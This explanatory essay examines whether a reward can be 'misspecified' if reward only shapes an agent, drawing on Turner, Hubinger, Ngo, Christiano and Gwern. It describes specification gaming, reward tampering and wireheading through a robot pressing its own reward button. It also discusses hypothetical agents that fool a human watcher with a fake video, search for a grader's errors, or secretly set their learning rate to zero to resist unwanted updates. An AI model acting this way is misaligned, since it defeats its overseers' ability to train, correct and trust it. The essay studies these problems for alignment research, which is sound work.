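# Can a reward be misspecified if reward only shapes an agent and is not its goal?

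## What it means to call a reward misspecified

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what the designers of an AI system want from it and the reward they use to train it. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives examples of objectives that went wrong: simulated robots that exploited bugs in their simulator to wiggle up walls, a tic-tac-toe program that won by making moves that crashed its opponent's software, and real-world recommendation systems that learned to serve extremist content because some users found it engaging. People usually conclude that the designers in such cases wrote down the wrong objective.

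Alex Turner and some other researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, have questioned that verdict. Their view, called the shaping view here, is that a reward changes a system during training but is not in itself a goal that the system goes on to pursue. If they are right, it is no longer obvious that a reward expresses an objective that designers could get wrong.

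### One robot and one mug

Rudner and Toner explain specification with a robot that has to move a mug, and the same example can illustrate the basic terms. The robot's engineers write a *reward function*, the rule or process that assigns a number to its behaviour during training. It might give one point if the mug ends up on its coaster, and deduct a little for every second that passes and more for anything broken. The *policy* maps situations to actions, which here means mapping camera images and joint angles to motor commands. In current systems it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. One attempt at the task is an *episode*, and the rewards of an episode add up to its *return*. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the robot meets in training and how often it meets each one. For this robot, it might consist of three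 kitchens, always in daylight, with mostly white mugs.

An *update* is a change to the weights in response to what has just happened. The learning algorithm nudges them so that actions which led to a high return become more probable in similar situations. In the simplest of the policy-gradient methods, the setting that Turner's argument addresses, the rule for a single action is:

change in weights = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

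Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in situation s, ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that action more probable, R is the return, and α is a small constant that sets the size of the step. Most algorithms replace R with the difference between this return and the one the policy usually gets, so an average episode changes the weights little. The reward enters the rule as a multiplier. Engineers decide separately whether the robot also receives the reward as an input, as it does the camera image. Once they stop training, the updates stop, and the reward function has no direct effect on what the robot does.

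### The usual division of failures

Standard accounts of failure start from objectives. Rudner and Toner distinguish three, which they call "specifications". The *ideal objective* is the full description of what the designers want. For a robot delivering a mug, this means that the mug arrives in reasonable time and neither it nor anything else breaks. The *design objective* is the proxy the designers build in, perhaps a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong location. The *revealed objective* is whatever best describes the robot's behaviour once people use it.

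Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the terms outer and inner alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They treat training as a search through possible weights for those that score well on a *base objective*, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. The resulting network may itself be an optimizer, meaning that it searches internally through possible plans for those that rank high on some criterion, which they call the *mesa-objective*. This is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores in training, not one that a programmer wrote. The outer alignment problem is to make the base objective match the programmers' intended goal, and the inner alignment problem is to make the mesa-objective match the base objective.

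Taken strictly, the 2019 definition of inner alignment covers only networks that search internally, because a network that merely reacts to its inputs has no mesa-objective to align. Most people now use "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" more loosely. Outer alignment holds if the training objective matches what the designers want, and inner alignment holds if the trained system pursues that objective.

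*Specification gaming* is scoring well on the stated task or reward in a way the designers did not intend. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a Lego-stacking task in which the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. *Goal misgeneralization* is pursuing an unintended goal in new situations even though the training rewards were correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and trained beside an expert bot that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept following while its score fell. They write that there was "no reward misspecification".

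The scheme is less clear in use, and two 2025 papers classify the same defect differently. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recognises two sources of misalignment, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. It connects goal misgeneralization with *under*specified specifications, meaning that several goals fit the training data equally well, which places underspecification on the inner side. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) keeps the label "goal misspecification" for outer failures and names underspecification as a frequent cause of them, which places it on the outer side.

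Researchers have classified reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the mechanism that computes its reward, even less consistently. Krakovna and colleagues discuss it as part of the problem of specification gaming, while Bengio and colleagues say it can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. Richard Ngo, in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), puts it in a third category because neither of the other two seemed quite right to him.

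### What the dispute is about

Behind the usual division lies an assumption that the design objective is a candidate goal, something the trained system might take up faithfully or unfaithfully. The field's own teaching material wavers on the point. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, an introduction for beginners, explains that reinforcement learning formalises the idea that rewarding an agent for its behaviour makes it more likely to repeat that behaviour. A little further down, it describes the agent's goal as maximising cumulative reward, and it sets out the learning problem as finding the policy π with the greatest expected return:

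J(π) = E[R(τ)]

where τ stands for an episode and E for the average over the episodes that the policy would produce. The formula commits nobody to very much. It ranks policies from the outside, and a designer can use it without supposing that any policy contains a representation of J. The word "goal" is what adds the extra claim.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner accepts that reward makes behaviour more likely to be repeated but rejects the description of it as the agent's goal. He advises designers to ask how training can produce good cognition instead of looking for objectives that would be safe to maximise. If that is the only question, a policy turns out well or badly because of its training history, and "the objective was wrong" is at best a loose way of referring to part of that history. The opposing view is that a reward can still favour the wrong things and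 that a name for this is useful.

Both sides can agree on how reward affects an agent. Hubinger and colleagues had already pointed out in 2019 that after training, the direct output of a learned algorithm no longer depends on the base objective. They did not conclude from this that the base objective could not be wrong.

### Three senses of "misspecified"

People who call a reward misspecified may mean any of three faults. The division and labels are this report's own; the literature has no settled names for these faults.

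A reward is *misspecified as a target* if an agent that maximised it would do something the designers do not want. In principle, one can carry out this thought experiment before any training, with only the reward function and a description of the world. It corresponds to a later definition by Hubinger that Turner quotes in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* (2022), which describes outer alignment as finding a reward function such that a model which optimises for it would be desirable. The test is severe because a capable maximiser would look for any error in the scoring, however remote from ordinary use.

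A reward is *misspecified as feedback* if, in situations that occurred in training, it favoured behaviour the designers did not want. The training record is the evidence for this. What the function would have returned in situations that never came up is irrelevant, because those values never affected the weights. Ngo's essay gradually moves towards this sense. He first sorts bad behaviour by whether it scores high or low on the original reward. He then notes that this requires applying the reward in new environments, where there may be many reasonable ways to extend it, so he asks instead whether the failure was caused mainly by incorrect training rewards or by the learner's *inductive biases*, its own tendencies to generalise one way and not another.

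A reward is *misspecified as a tool* if, with a given learner and given data, it does not produce the goals the designers intended. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which does not have to look like the finished statue. The same reward function can therefore work well with one learner and badly with another. Krakovna and colleagues make the related observation that, when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so the poorer one can end up closer to what the designers wanted.

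A variation on the mug robot shows how a reward can be misspecified in one sense but not in others. Suppose a ceiling camera does the scoring, and the robot gets one point if the camera's image classifier reports a mug on the coaster at the end of the episode. The reward is faulty as a target, because an agent that maximised it would lay a photograph of a mug on the coaster whenever that was quicker and fooled the classifier. Suppose also that the training kitchens contain no photographs and the classifier makes no mistakes there, so the robot gets its point exactly when a real mug has reached the coaster. The reward is then sound as feedback. If the trained robot carries real mugs in its owner's kitchen and ignores the pictures on the fridge, the reward was also sound as a tool, though nobody could have known that from the reward function alone.

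The opposite pattern appears in a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues. An agent trains in mazes where it gets 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. If reaching doors is all the designers want, the reward is sound as a target. It is also sound as feedback, because the agent scored only when it reached a door. But "1 for reaching something red" would have given the same score in every training episode. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the red objects. The reward was therefore an unreliable tool with that training data. Shah and colleagues would not call it misspecified, and this fits ordinary usage, since many people would sooner blame the mazes.

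### Why the diagnosis matters

Someone fixing a misbehaving system can change the reward, the data or the learner, depending on which caused the problem. For the Lego arm, the natural place to start is the reward, since the arm received reward for flipping the block during training itself. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller reward would include the conditions that the red block's top face is above its bottom face and that its bottom face lines up with the top of the blue block.

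Often the behaviour alone does not show whether the reward is misspecified. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a paper on teaching reinforcement learning, describes two cases in a small simulated world with pits, which differ only in the reward for falling into a pit. Above 7.774, ending in the nearest pit becomes the best policy under the reward as written. At +20, the learning algorithm found that policy in all ten runs, so the reward needs to be corrected. At +5, the agent also sought out the pit, although this was not the best policy. It was under-trained and had settled for a convenient shortcut, so the problem to fix is in the learner. Removing the bonus would presumably stop the behaviour too, but the learner might still fall for the next shortcut. The paper acknowledges that its authors at first misread the +5 case as reward hacking, a common name for specification gaming.

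For harder cases, Ngo proposes measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few of them would have been enough, the rewards were to blame. If the learner was so strongly biased towards the bad behaviour that it would have emerged under almost any rewards, something else was to blame. He calls this only a rough classification, since rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a policy does. The DeepMind document likewise warns that incorrect training inputs and flawed cognition "may not be clearly separable".

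Sometimes the training data are the easiest thing to change. In a grid world that Shah and colleagues built, an agent gets +1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Another agent was trained with the same reward on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include stretches without monsters. It behaved almost exactly like an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

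A small penalty for picking up shields might also have worked. Shields are useful while monsters are around, so the penalty would have made the reward a less accurate description of what the designers wanted but, given the short episodes, possibly a better way to train the agent.

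## The trash robot and the reward button: the argument that reward is not a goal

The claim that reward is not a goal sounds odd because, in ordinary speech, a reward is something its recipient wants. Turner's main illustration in *Reward is not the optimization target* is a robot that puts trash in a trash can. Whenever the robot does this, a human presses a button that delivers a reward, which triggers an update to the robot's network. At some point the robot works out that the button causes the updates. Turner asks why it would press the button itself.

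In Turner's view, the robot has no reason to press the button, though many people would expect it to. They would expect *wireheading*, which means getting reward by acting on its source instead of doing the task. To avoid the connotations of "reward", Turner uses the term "cognition-updater" instead. The robot can foresee that pressing the button would trigger an update, which would strengthen its tendency to press and so make it press more often, but that doesn't give it a reason to press. Its rewards so far have arrived while it was recognising trash and working out how to grip it, so the updates have strengthened those processes. If the robot cares about anything by now, Turner argues, it probably cares about trash getting put away. Becoming a button-presser would make it put away less trash, so a robot with foresight has a reason to leave the button alone.

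That last step requires much more of the robot than the others do. The robot will lack a motive to press the button if its training never included pressing it, but to have a motive against pressing it, the robot must have goals, understand how training would change them, and want to protect them. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the post, pointed out that such a robot might well want control of the button, to stop anyone from using it to change its goals. He would call that power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but the trainer may lose control of the button in either case.

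A less reflective robot could bump into the button while exploring, and if a reward followed, it would become more likely to press the button again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can model what pressing it would do. This is sensible, but it implies that nothing in the learning rule stops an accidental press from being reinforced.

Turner also describes how an agent could come to value reward itself. Someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may have that thought strengthened along with the eating. When asked why a robot would not have such thoughts early in training, Turner replies that a robot in a blue room might just as well think that putting trash away makes the walls blue. This is a fair answer for a network that starts with no concept of reward, but Turner later revised it for language models, which may have the concept before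 reinforcement learning begins.

### Three claims under one title

Turner's title covers at least three claims, and an objection to one of them can leave the others standing.

The first is about the meaning of "reward". In reinforcement learning, the word refers to a number that the training process uses, and the definition doesn't imply that the trained system values it. This is hard to dispute. Richard Ngo, commenting on the post, suggested always distinguishing the optimization target of the learning algorithm from that of the policy it produces. He disliked the post's title because it implies that there is only one optimization target.

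The second claim is that a reward function does not represent a goal. Turner contrasts it with a utility function, which expresses how good outcomes are relative to each other. He thinks a reward function is better understood as a reinforcement schedule, which determines when training changes the network and by how much.

Some work on learning algorithms supports him here. Adding the same constant to every outcome's value doesn't change the preference a utility function expresses, so 2 and 1 express the same preference as 1 and 0, but it can make a difference to training. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a choice between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. They used natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps when the sampled action was improbable, and subtracted a constant from the rewards before each update. When they subtracted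 −1, so that the learner in effect trained on 2 and 1, some runs settled on the worse action: 5%, 14% and 22% of them at three different step sizes. Subtracting any constant between 0 and 1 guarantees that the learner ends up with the better action. With 2 and 1, merely trying the worse action makes it more probable, so trying it several times early on can lead the learner to keep choosing it. With 0.5 and −0.5, trying the worse action makes it less probable. The preference is the same in both cases, so a reward function does something in training that a statement of preference would not, though this doesn't show that it states no preference at all.

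The third claim is a forecast that deep reinforcement learning will not produce systems that mainly pursue reward. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward with the task left undone to doing the task without reward. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward. He does expect intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward, though he says he holds his model of how this happens weakly. He also allows that the forecast might depend on the choice of algorithm, whereas he thinks the second claim holds for any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates.

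### One update, worked through

The simplest policy-gradient method is called REINFORCE. Suppose the robot has only two actions, binning the trash and waiting. Its policy stores one adjustable number for each, called a *logit* and written θ, and turns the two logits into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

π(bin) = exp(θ_bin) / [exp(θ_bin) + exp(θ_wait)]

The robot samples an action according to these probabilities and receives a reward R. As *Small steps no more* (2025) sets out the rule, the logits then change as follows, with α again standing for the step size:

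action taken: θ increases by α × (1 − π) × R

action not taken: θ decreases by α × π × R

Suppose both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50, and α is 1. The robot bins the trash and gets a reward of 1. The logit for binning rises to 0.5, the logit for waiting falls to −0.5, and the probability of binning goes from 0.50 to 0.73. A second success raises it to 0.82. The steps get smaller because the factor 1 − π shrinks as the action becomes more probable.

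The robot keeps only the pair of logits. If the trainer stopped all updates at this point and disconnected the button, the robot would still bin trash 82% of the time.

Now suppose that waiting would have earned a reward of 1,000. The robot did not wait, so that number does not enter the calculation. The logit for waiting still fell by 0.5 after the first success, because making one action more probable makes the other less probable. It would have fallen by the same amount if the reward for waiting had been 0. The reward for an action affects training only if the robot samples that action. This is the arithmetic behind Turner's answer about the button, since a robot that has never pressed it has never had an update from pressing it.

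The arithmetic covers only actions, though, while Turner's argument is about the robot's thoughts. His post originally said that reward reinforces the computations that led up to it. In November 2022 he added a correction, saying that this is not true in general and that reward instead makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. This matters for a large network because an update moves the weights in whatever direction makes the rewarded action more probable, which can create a computation that played no part in the original decision. The robot's not thinking about reward when it binned the trash is therefore some evidence about what the update will strengthen, but it doesn't guarantee that the update won't strengthen thoughts about reward.

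### A button that pays a hundred

The example looks different once the robot has some chance of pressing the button. Let binning trash pay 1 and pressing the button pay 100, and let the robot press the button with a probability of 0.001 and bin trash the rest of the time. For two actions, the expected change in the button's logit is:

α × π(button) × [1 − π(button)] × (100 − 1)

With α = 1 this comes to 0.001 × 0.999 × 99, or about 0.099. It is positive, so on average training pushes the policy towards the button, even though the robot may have no concept of reward.

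No single try matches this average. On 999 tries out of 1,000, the robot bins trash and the button's logit falls by about 0.001. On the other try, the button's logit jumps by 99.9 and the logit for binning falls by the same amount, after which the robot presses the button practically every time. The outcome therefore depends on whether the robot ever presses the button. If the policy stays fixed, the chance of no press in 1,000 tries is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%. If the robot learns after each try, that chance rises to about 58%, because every successful trip to the bin makes the button a little less likely. After 1,000 tries without a press, the button's probability has dropped to about one in 3,000.

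With unlimited training, the robot still learns to press the button. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proved that under this learning rule, an action's probability cannot fall faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of tries, so the learner keeps trying every action. In the example, only about 2% of runs would still be without a press after a million tries. *Small steps no more* extends the result to any constant step size, showing that if two actions differ in average reward, the probability of the one with the higher average almost surely tends to 1.

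This can take a long time. *Small steps no more* ran simulations with four actions, using ten runs at each step size and a million tries per run. At step sizes of 1 and 10, all the runs quickly found the best action. At 100, one run was still far from it at the end, and at 1,000, three were. The proofs cover only *bandits*, problems in which each decision stands alone and the available actions never change, so they do not cover a robot that can lock the door to the room with the button. Even for bandits, the result depends on the algorithm. Chung and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient with the wrong constant can leave a learner choosing the worse action forever.

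This training therefore optimises expected reward, but the policy need not aim for reward. Ngo drew an analogy with evolution, where it is not a mistake to say that evolution optimises for genetic fitness even though humans are not trying to maximise it.

Turner's test can also be hard to apply to a robot that has learned to press the button. The robot seems to be a reward optimizer because it reliably chooses reward without the task over doing the task. But if the trainer disconnects the button and stops all updates, the robot will keep pressing it, whereas an agent that pursued reward, and knew about the change, would look for reward elsewhere. The robot has a habit that reward produced, much as the trash-binning robot does.

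### Algorithms that do aim at reward

Some algorithms do have reward as their target in the full sense, and Turner discusses two of them. *Value iteration* is a planning method that needs a complete model of the environment. It keeps a table with a value for every state and repeatedly recalculates each entry from its neighbours:

V(s) = the largest value, over the available actions, of r + γV(s′)

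Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that the action leads to, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose the robot is in a room with a trash can, and the button is two rooms away. Binning trash gives a reward of 1, pressing the button gives 100, and either one ends the episode. Let γ be 0.9. The first round of calculation gives the button's room a value of 100, the second gives the room next to it 90, and the third gives the robot's own room 81. Since 81 is more than 1, the robot sets off for the button. It does so without ever having pressed the button, because the reward function itself enters the calculation that picks the action. In Turner's version of the example, cocaine on the other side of the world carries a huge reward, and value iteration eventually sends you there.

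The other example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total of future reward. No real computer could run it. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, and adds that it would kill people first, unless its designers gave it something like a constant reward. He argues that this doesn't matter in practice, because he knows of no real training process that has AIXI as its limit.

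He also dismisses the theorems that guarantee convergence to an optimal policy, because learning algorithms generally get such guarantees only if they keep trying every action, and a real-world agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself. This is a good point about robots in real kitchens, but it is weaker for training in simulation, where engineers can restart a robot as often as they like after it presses the button or drives off a roof.

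### Does selection favour reward-seekers?

Turner argues that training need not produce agents that pursue reward, even though it keeps whatever earns reward. The same reasoning would predict that evolution, which selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, the success of an organism and its relatives in passing on their genes), produced creatures that aim at it, and it did not. He also argues more directly that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selection for reward is then equally strong selection for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, so the scores alone don't favor an agent that pursues reward over one that pursues the goal or red objects.

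Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who commented on the post, doubted that the conditions for such a tie would hold. He argued that unless the designers take extraordinary care, reward and task completion will differ somewhere even in normal operation. A system that understands the world well could then score better by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, and he expected gradient descent to favour such a system over time. He considered a better score a strong reason in itself to expect one policy over another. He also found the evolutionary analogy weak, because human brains do much besides reinforcement learning and because people do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, which he thought further selection would strengthen.

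Turner answered that the evolutionary case only had to refute the inference that selecting for something produces an agent that optimises it, and one counterexample is enough for that. He then argued that an agent can influence what it learns from. Suppose an agent has been trained with a reward of 1 for each raspberry, and it comes across a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it cares about raspberries and foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries instead, it can stay out of the maze, so the reward of 100 never updates its weights. Another commenter found this combination of abilities bizarre, because an agent able to predict the effect of an update could also predict the reward, and would go for the blueberry unless something else held it back.

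Turner is right that selection for reward does not by itself show that the result will pursue reward. But the tie he describes depends on accurate scoring, and Christiano's objection is strongest where scoring goes wrong. Suppose the trainer sometimes presses the button for a can that only looks full. A robot that aims to make the trainer press the button now outscores one that aims to put trash away, and so does one that aims to make cans look full. Errors in the reward therefore select against the intended goal but don't necessarily favour reward itself. Which goal replaces it depends on which errors occur and which ideas the network already has. Steven Byrnes, another researcher in the discussion, would have softened Turner's claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily", and the arguments support that version better.

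### How narrow is the argument?

The most persistent critic of the essay has been Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI who publishes as Gwern. He has called it harmful and said its claim applies only to a "narrow (and largely obsolete)" class of agents that excludes humans and language models. He maintains that reward is the target for both humans and language models.

In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the post to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust the policy directly without planning in a model of the environment. In an exchange with Gwern, he admitted that he should have stated this limit at the start, and agreed that tree search and backward induction do optimise reward. But he thought the post's lesson applies more widely than the model-free case it analyses.

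Turner and Gwern disagree about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, which searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to judge the positions it reaches. Turner denies that the whole system optimises reward, because so much depends on the network's learned judgement, which may track something that usually accompanies winning, such as capturing pieces. Gwern considers the network a kind of cache for the search. Given enough search, the program reaches the ends of games, where the actual result corrects the network's errors, and programs of this type do give up pieces or territory to make a win more secure. Gwern is right about unlimited search, but real programs stop far short of it. Turner's criterion, how much a system relies on searching with an explicit reward, is a matter of degree, so the two may be describing opposite ends of one scale.

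Another of Gwern's objections applies within the limits Turner set. A model-free algorithm can train a policy that itself works like a learning algorithm. Suppose a machine has two arms and only the left one pays. A simple network with no inputs, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the left arm. If the paying arm changes after training stops, the network keeps pulling left, as Turner would predict. Now suppose REINFORCE trains a recurrent network, which has a memory, on a machine whose paying arm changes from time to time. The network receives its past rewards as input. After training, when the paying arm changes, it pulls the wrong arm a few times (Gwern supposes five) and then switches. Its weights are frozen, so the policy itself is using reward to decide what to do next.

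This refutes any claim that policy-gradient training cannot produce a system that tracks reward. It is less clear whether the recurrent network counts as a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the machine offers no task apart from the payout. Testing this would require giving the network a choice between the payout and something else that had always come with it.

The word "obsolete" seems too strong. *Small steps no more* lists fine-tuning large language models among the main uses of gradient methods like the one it analyses, so Turner's restriction to policy gradients still covers much of current practice. The network at the start of training has changed more than the training method. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that starting with a pretrained language model would change the initial computations in ways he had not yet tried to analyse.

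### Not pursued, but possibly still wrong

For this reason, Turner advised against looking for objectives that would be safe to maximise and recommended asking only how training produces good cognition. Ngo agreed that in theory only good cognition matters, but called the conclusion an overcorrection. He wrote that improving the reward is a very good way to move an agent towards the desired cognition, and that there are very few others. For example, rewarding an agent for lying to its trainers will tend to make it less honest. Turner accepted that designers should not reward obviously bad behaviour. But he said he had relatively little idea how else to improve a reward function, because he did not know how a given schedule of rewards translates into an agent's cognition.

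Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper that introduced inner and outer alignment, asked whether it matters if a reward function is called an "objective". Two people could agree that a reward function affects behaviour only through reinforcement and does not encode the model's goal, but disagree about whether to call it an objective. They would still make the same predictions about every training run. Turner thought the word matters anyway, because it leads people who know better to reason as if the agent had adopted the reward as its goal.

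One can accept that a reward function is a schedule of updates and still say that the schedule contains a mistake. The button's expected update was positive because 100 is more than 1. With 0.1 in place of 100, the same formula would have given a negative number, and training would have pushed the robot towards the bin. If the designers had meant to type 0.1, a typing error would have determined what kind of robot they got, and we could explain this without supposing that the robot wanted reward.

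Turner's premise does not rule that out. It also leaves open whether the 100 is still a mistake if training ends before the robot ever presses the button, and what standard to use when a reward that doesn't match the designers' wishes happens to train a better robot.

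## The gold-coin maze: must a reward describe the goal it produces?

Designers could judge a reward by how well it describes the goal they intend, or only by the agent that training produces. These two standards lead to different judgments in an example that Turner worked out with Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper on inner and outer alignment. The example appears in an appendix to *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, as a dialogue between Turner and an imagined Hubinger. The real Hubinger called the dialogue a pretty reasonable representation of his views.

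An agent with a body learns to solve mazes, each with a gold coin at the end. A watcher behind one-way glass presses a reward button whenever the agent seems to have reached the coin by honestly solving the maze. Turner supposes that training goes well and the agent comes to care about gold coins. By this he means that in any situation it could realistically get into, the agent reliably reaches a gold coin if it believes one is nearby, and it ignores silver coins and yellow objects.

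The agent could still fool the watcher by replacing the window with a display and playing a convincing video of itself touching gold, while in the real room it touched a silver coin. The button presses also fit more than one goal, since an agent that went for any metal disc would have earned the same presses. Turner thinks neither fault matters here, because the agent wants gold coins and has no use for a video.

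### Was the watcher's reward misspecified?

The reward would be misspecified if it were the agent's target. An agent that maximised button presses would install the display, or wire up the button, whenever that was more reliable than solving mazes.

The reward is sound as feedback, provided the watcher made no mistakes in the mazes the agent ran. Nobody installed a display during training, so no press rewarded one. Every press followed behaviour that the designers wanted, so the ambiguity between gold coins and metal discs is not a fault in the feedback either.

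The reward is also sound as a tool, but only because Turner stipulated a good result. The imagined Hubinger objects. He grants that designers who had the gold-coin agent would not need to worry about the display, but expects that in reality they would need more reward data to rule out silver coins and possibly to discourage deception. He also mentions an incident in which a system learning from human ratings fooled a camera, but Turner sets this aside as a separate disagreement.

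A little arithmetic shows what the extra data would do. Suppose a fraction q of the mazes contain a silver coin that is easier to reach than the gold one, and touching any coin ends the episode. In those mazes, an agent that wants gold gets it with probability s. An agent that wants any metal disc takes the silver, and gets a press with probability e, the chance that the watcher mistakes silver for gold. In the other mazes both agents always succeed. The gold-seeker's average advantage per maze is then:

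q × (s − e)

Without silver coins, q is 0 and the scores can't separate the two agents, however well the watcher sees. If a tenth of the mazes contain silver, with s = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the gold-seeker averages 0.085 more presses per maze than the disc-seeker. If the watcher instead mistook silver for gold 95% of the time, the disc-seeker would be slightly ahead. Adding silver coins changes the data, while giving the watcher better glasses changes the reward. Neither change requires a watcher who can never be fooled.

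### Turner's case against outer alignment

Turner criticises a strategy that Paul Christiano described on the podcast AXRP in 2021. Christiano said he mostly uses "outer" and "inner" for a two-step plan. Designers first develop an objective that captures what humans want "well enough to be getting on with". Then they build a system that has internalised this objective, or at least does no optimising beyond it. The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether the objective was for the system to adopt or for ranking systems, and Christiano admitted to equivocating. He said it starts as a ranking of systems or behaviours, and the hope is that the system then adopts something like it.

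Turner summarises the plan more strictly: capture what we want to a very high degree, train the AI with the result, and get the AI to care exclusively about optimising it. He says he is not equally critical of everything that people have called outer and inner alignment. His case against this plan comes down to four claims:

1. Designers do not need *robust grading*, a scoring procedure that stays correct even when a capable agent searches for its errors.
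2. A loss function (the counterpart of a reward function, except that training pushes the loss down) is a tool for shaping a network and does not have to resemble what it makes.
3. Human values did not arise by people becoming faithful to the reward circuitry in their brains.
4. Any real score comes from some physical process, and a capable agent can raise it by tampering with that process, so outer alignment in the literal sense is impossible.

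He concludes that alignment researchers would do much better to drop this way of thinking in most situations.

### Grading that no agent can fool

The argument about grading depends on what the agent cares about. Suppose designers want diamonds, and they train an agent to find plans that a grader rates highly for diamond production. If they succeed completely, the agent cares about high ratings, and it will make diamonds only if it finds no better way to get those ratings. Turner is 95% confident that any such grader will give high ratings to some plans that have nothing to do with diamonds, because the space of plans is enormous, the agent searching it would be superintelligent, and real-world tasks are hard to define precisely. The designers would have built a system that works against itself, with the agent trying to trick a grader designed to resist it. An agent that cared about diamonds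 would have no reason to look for the grader's errors.

Turner is right that if the maze agent wants gold coins, nobody has to find a watcher who can see through fake videos. But an agent can find an error in its score without wanting a high score. It may run into one while exploring, like the trash robot that had a small chance of pressing its own button, and training will still update it on the wrong score. So Turner's argument removes the need for correct scores only in situations that never come up in training. Scores still have to be correct in the situations the learner encounters, and a more capable learner encounters more of them.

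Turner also argues that scores hardly matter late in training. A superintelligent AI could secretly set its learning rate to zero to avoid an update it didn't want, or set the loss itself to get one it did. He would therefore concentrate on the early and middle stages, when supervision is also easier. This argument assumes the AI has a great deal of control over its own training. Before then, there may be a long period when it can sometimes fool its supervisors but can't yet block an update, and wrong scores would still change it.

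Turner also finds support in researchers' failure to write down an objective that a powerful agent could safely maximise, even for a task as modest as duplicating a strawberry and then doing nothing else. He thinks these failures mostly count against the search for such objectives, rather than showing that alignment is hard, because they would have occurred whether or not it is easy to shape a network's values through training. That is fair, but it also means the failures are no evidence that shaping those values is easy.

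### A tool need not resemble its product

The claim that a loss function is a tool follows almost directly from how updates work, and Quintin Pope gave a real example. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, learned only by reducing its error in predicting text. Yet a user can easily prompt it to choose hard examples for its own future training, which doesn't minimise its error. Low error doesn't seem to be its goal. Turner thinks that whether GPT-3 *should* minimise its error over time is the wrong question.

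A reward can therefore train a good agent without describing what the agent should want. Animal trainers do this when they reward a dog for the first steps towards a trick. Turner also points out that if the reward in the maze has to match "get the gold coin", the designers can't adjust it to steer the agent's values and have to rely on the learner's inductive biases instead.

None of this makes a good reward easier to choose. One reviewer of Turner's essay agreed that loss functions shape networks without directly determining the resulting AI's goals, but thought this made alignment harder because it leaves designers with even less control. The objection seems sound, since designers mostly see how a network behaves in the situations they try, rather than what each update did to it. The essay also offers no rule as easy to apply as "reward what you want."

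### Did human values come from a failure of inner alignment?

Of the four claims, only the one about human values rests on how people learn. Turner holds that brain circuits issue rewards, for instance in response to sugar, and that people's values grow out of their history of such rewards. His account, which he calls *shard theory*, describes values as many separate influences on decisions, or "shards", each active in certain contexts. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade isn't doing what would most reliably set off his reward circuits. Turner infers that values such as altruism and protecting one's friends are failures of inner alignment with respect to those circuits. He argues that designers who tried to prevent all such failures would rule out the only process known to have produced human-compatible values.

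He adds that the circuits would make a terrible target. Doctors reported in 1986 that a 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain and could control the current herself. She found the stimulation erotic and began spending whole days on it, neglecting her hygiene and losing interest in her husband and children.

The argument depends on at least two contested premises: that the brain learns in much the same way as a deep reinforcement learning network, and that its innate circuits reward fairly simple things. If they also reward, say, the safety of friends, then the soldier departs less from what his circuits reward than Turner supposes.

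Someone who accepts a similar picture of the brain can still use the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment". In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes considers an AI in which one part issues rewards, much as innate drives do, and another learns to judge plans. He defines outer alignment as a match between the designer's intentions and the source code of the reward-issuing part, and inner alignment as a match between that code and the learned judgements. These definitions can be useful even if the two problems aren't solved separately.

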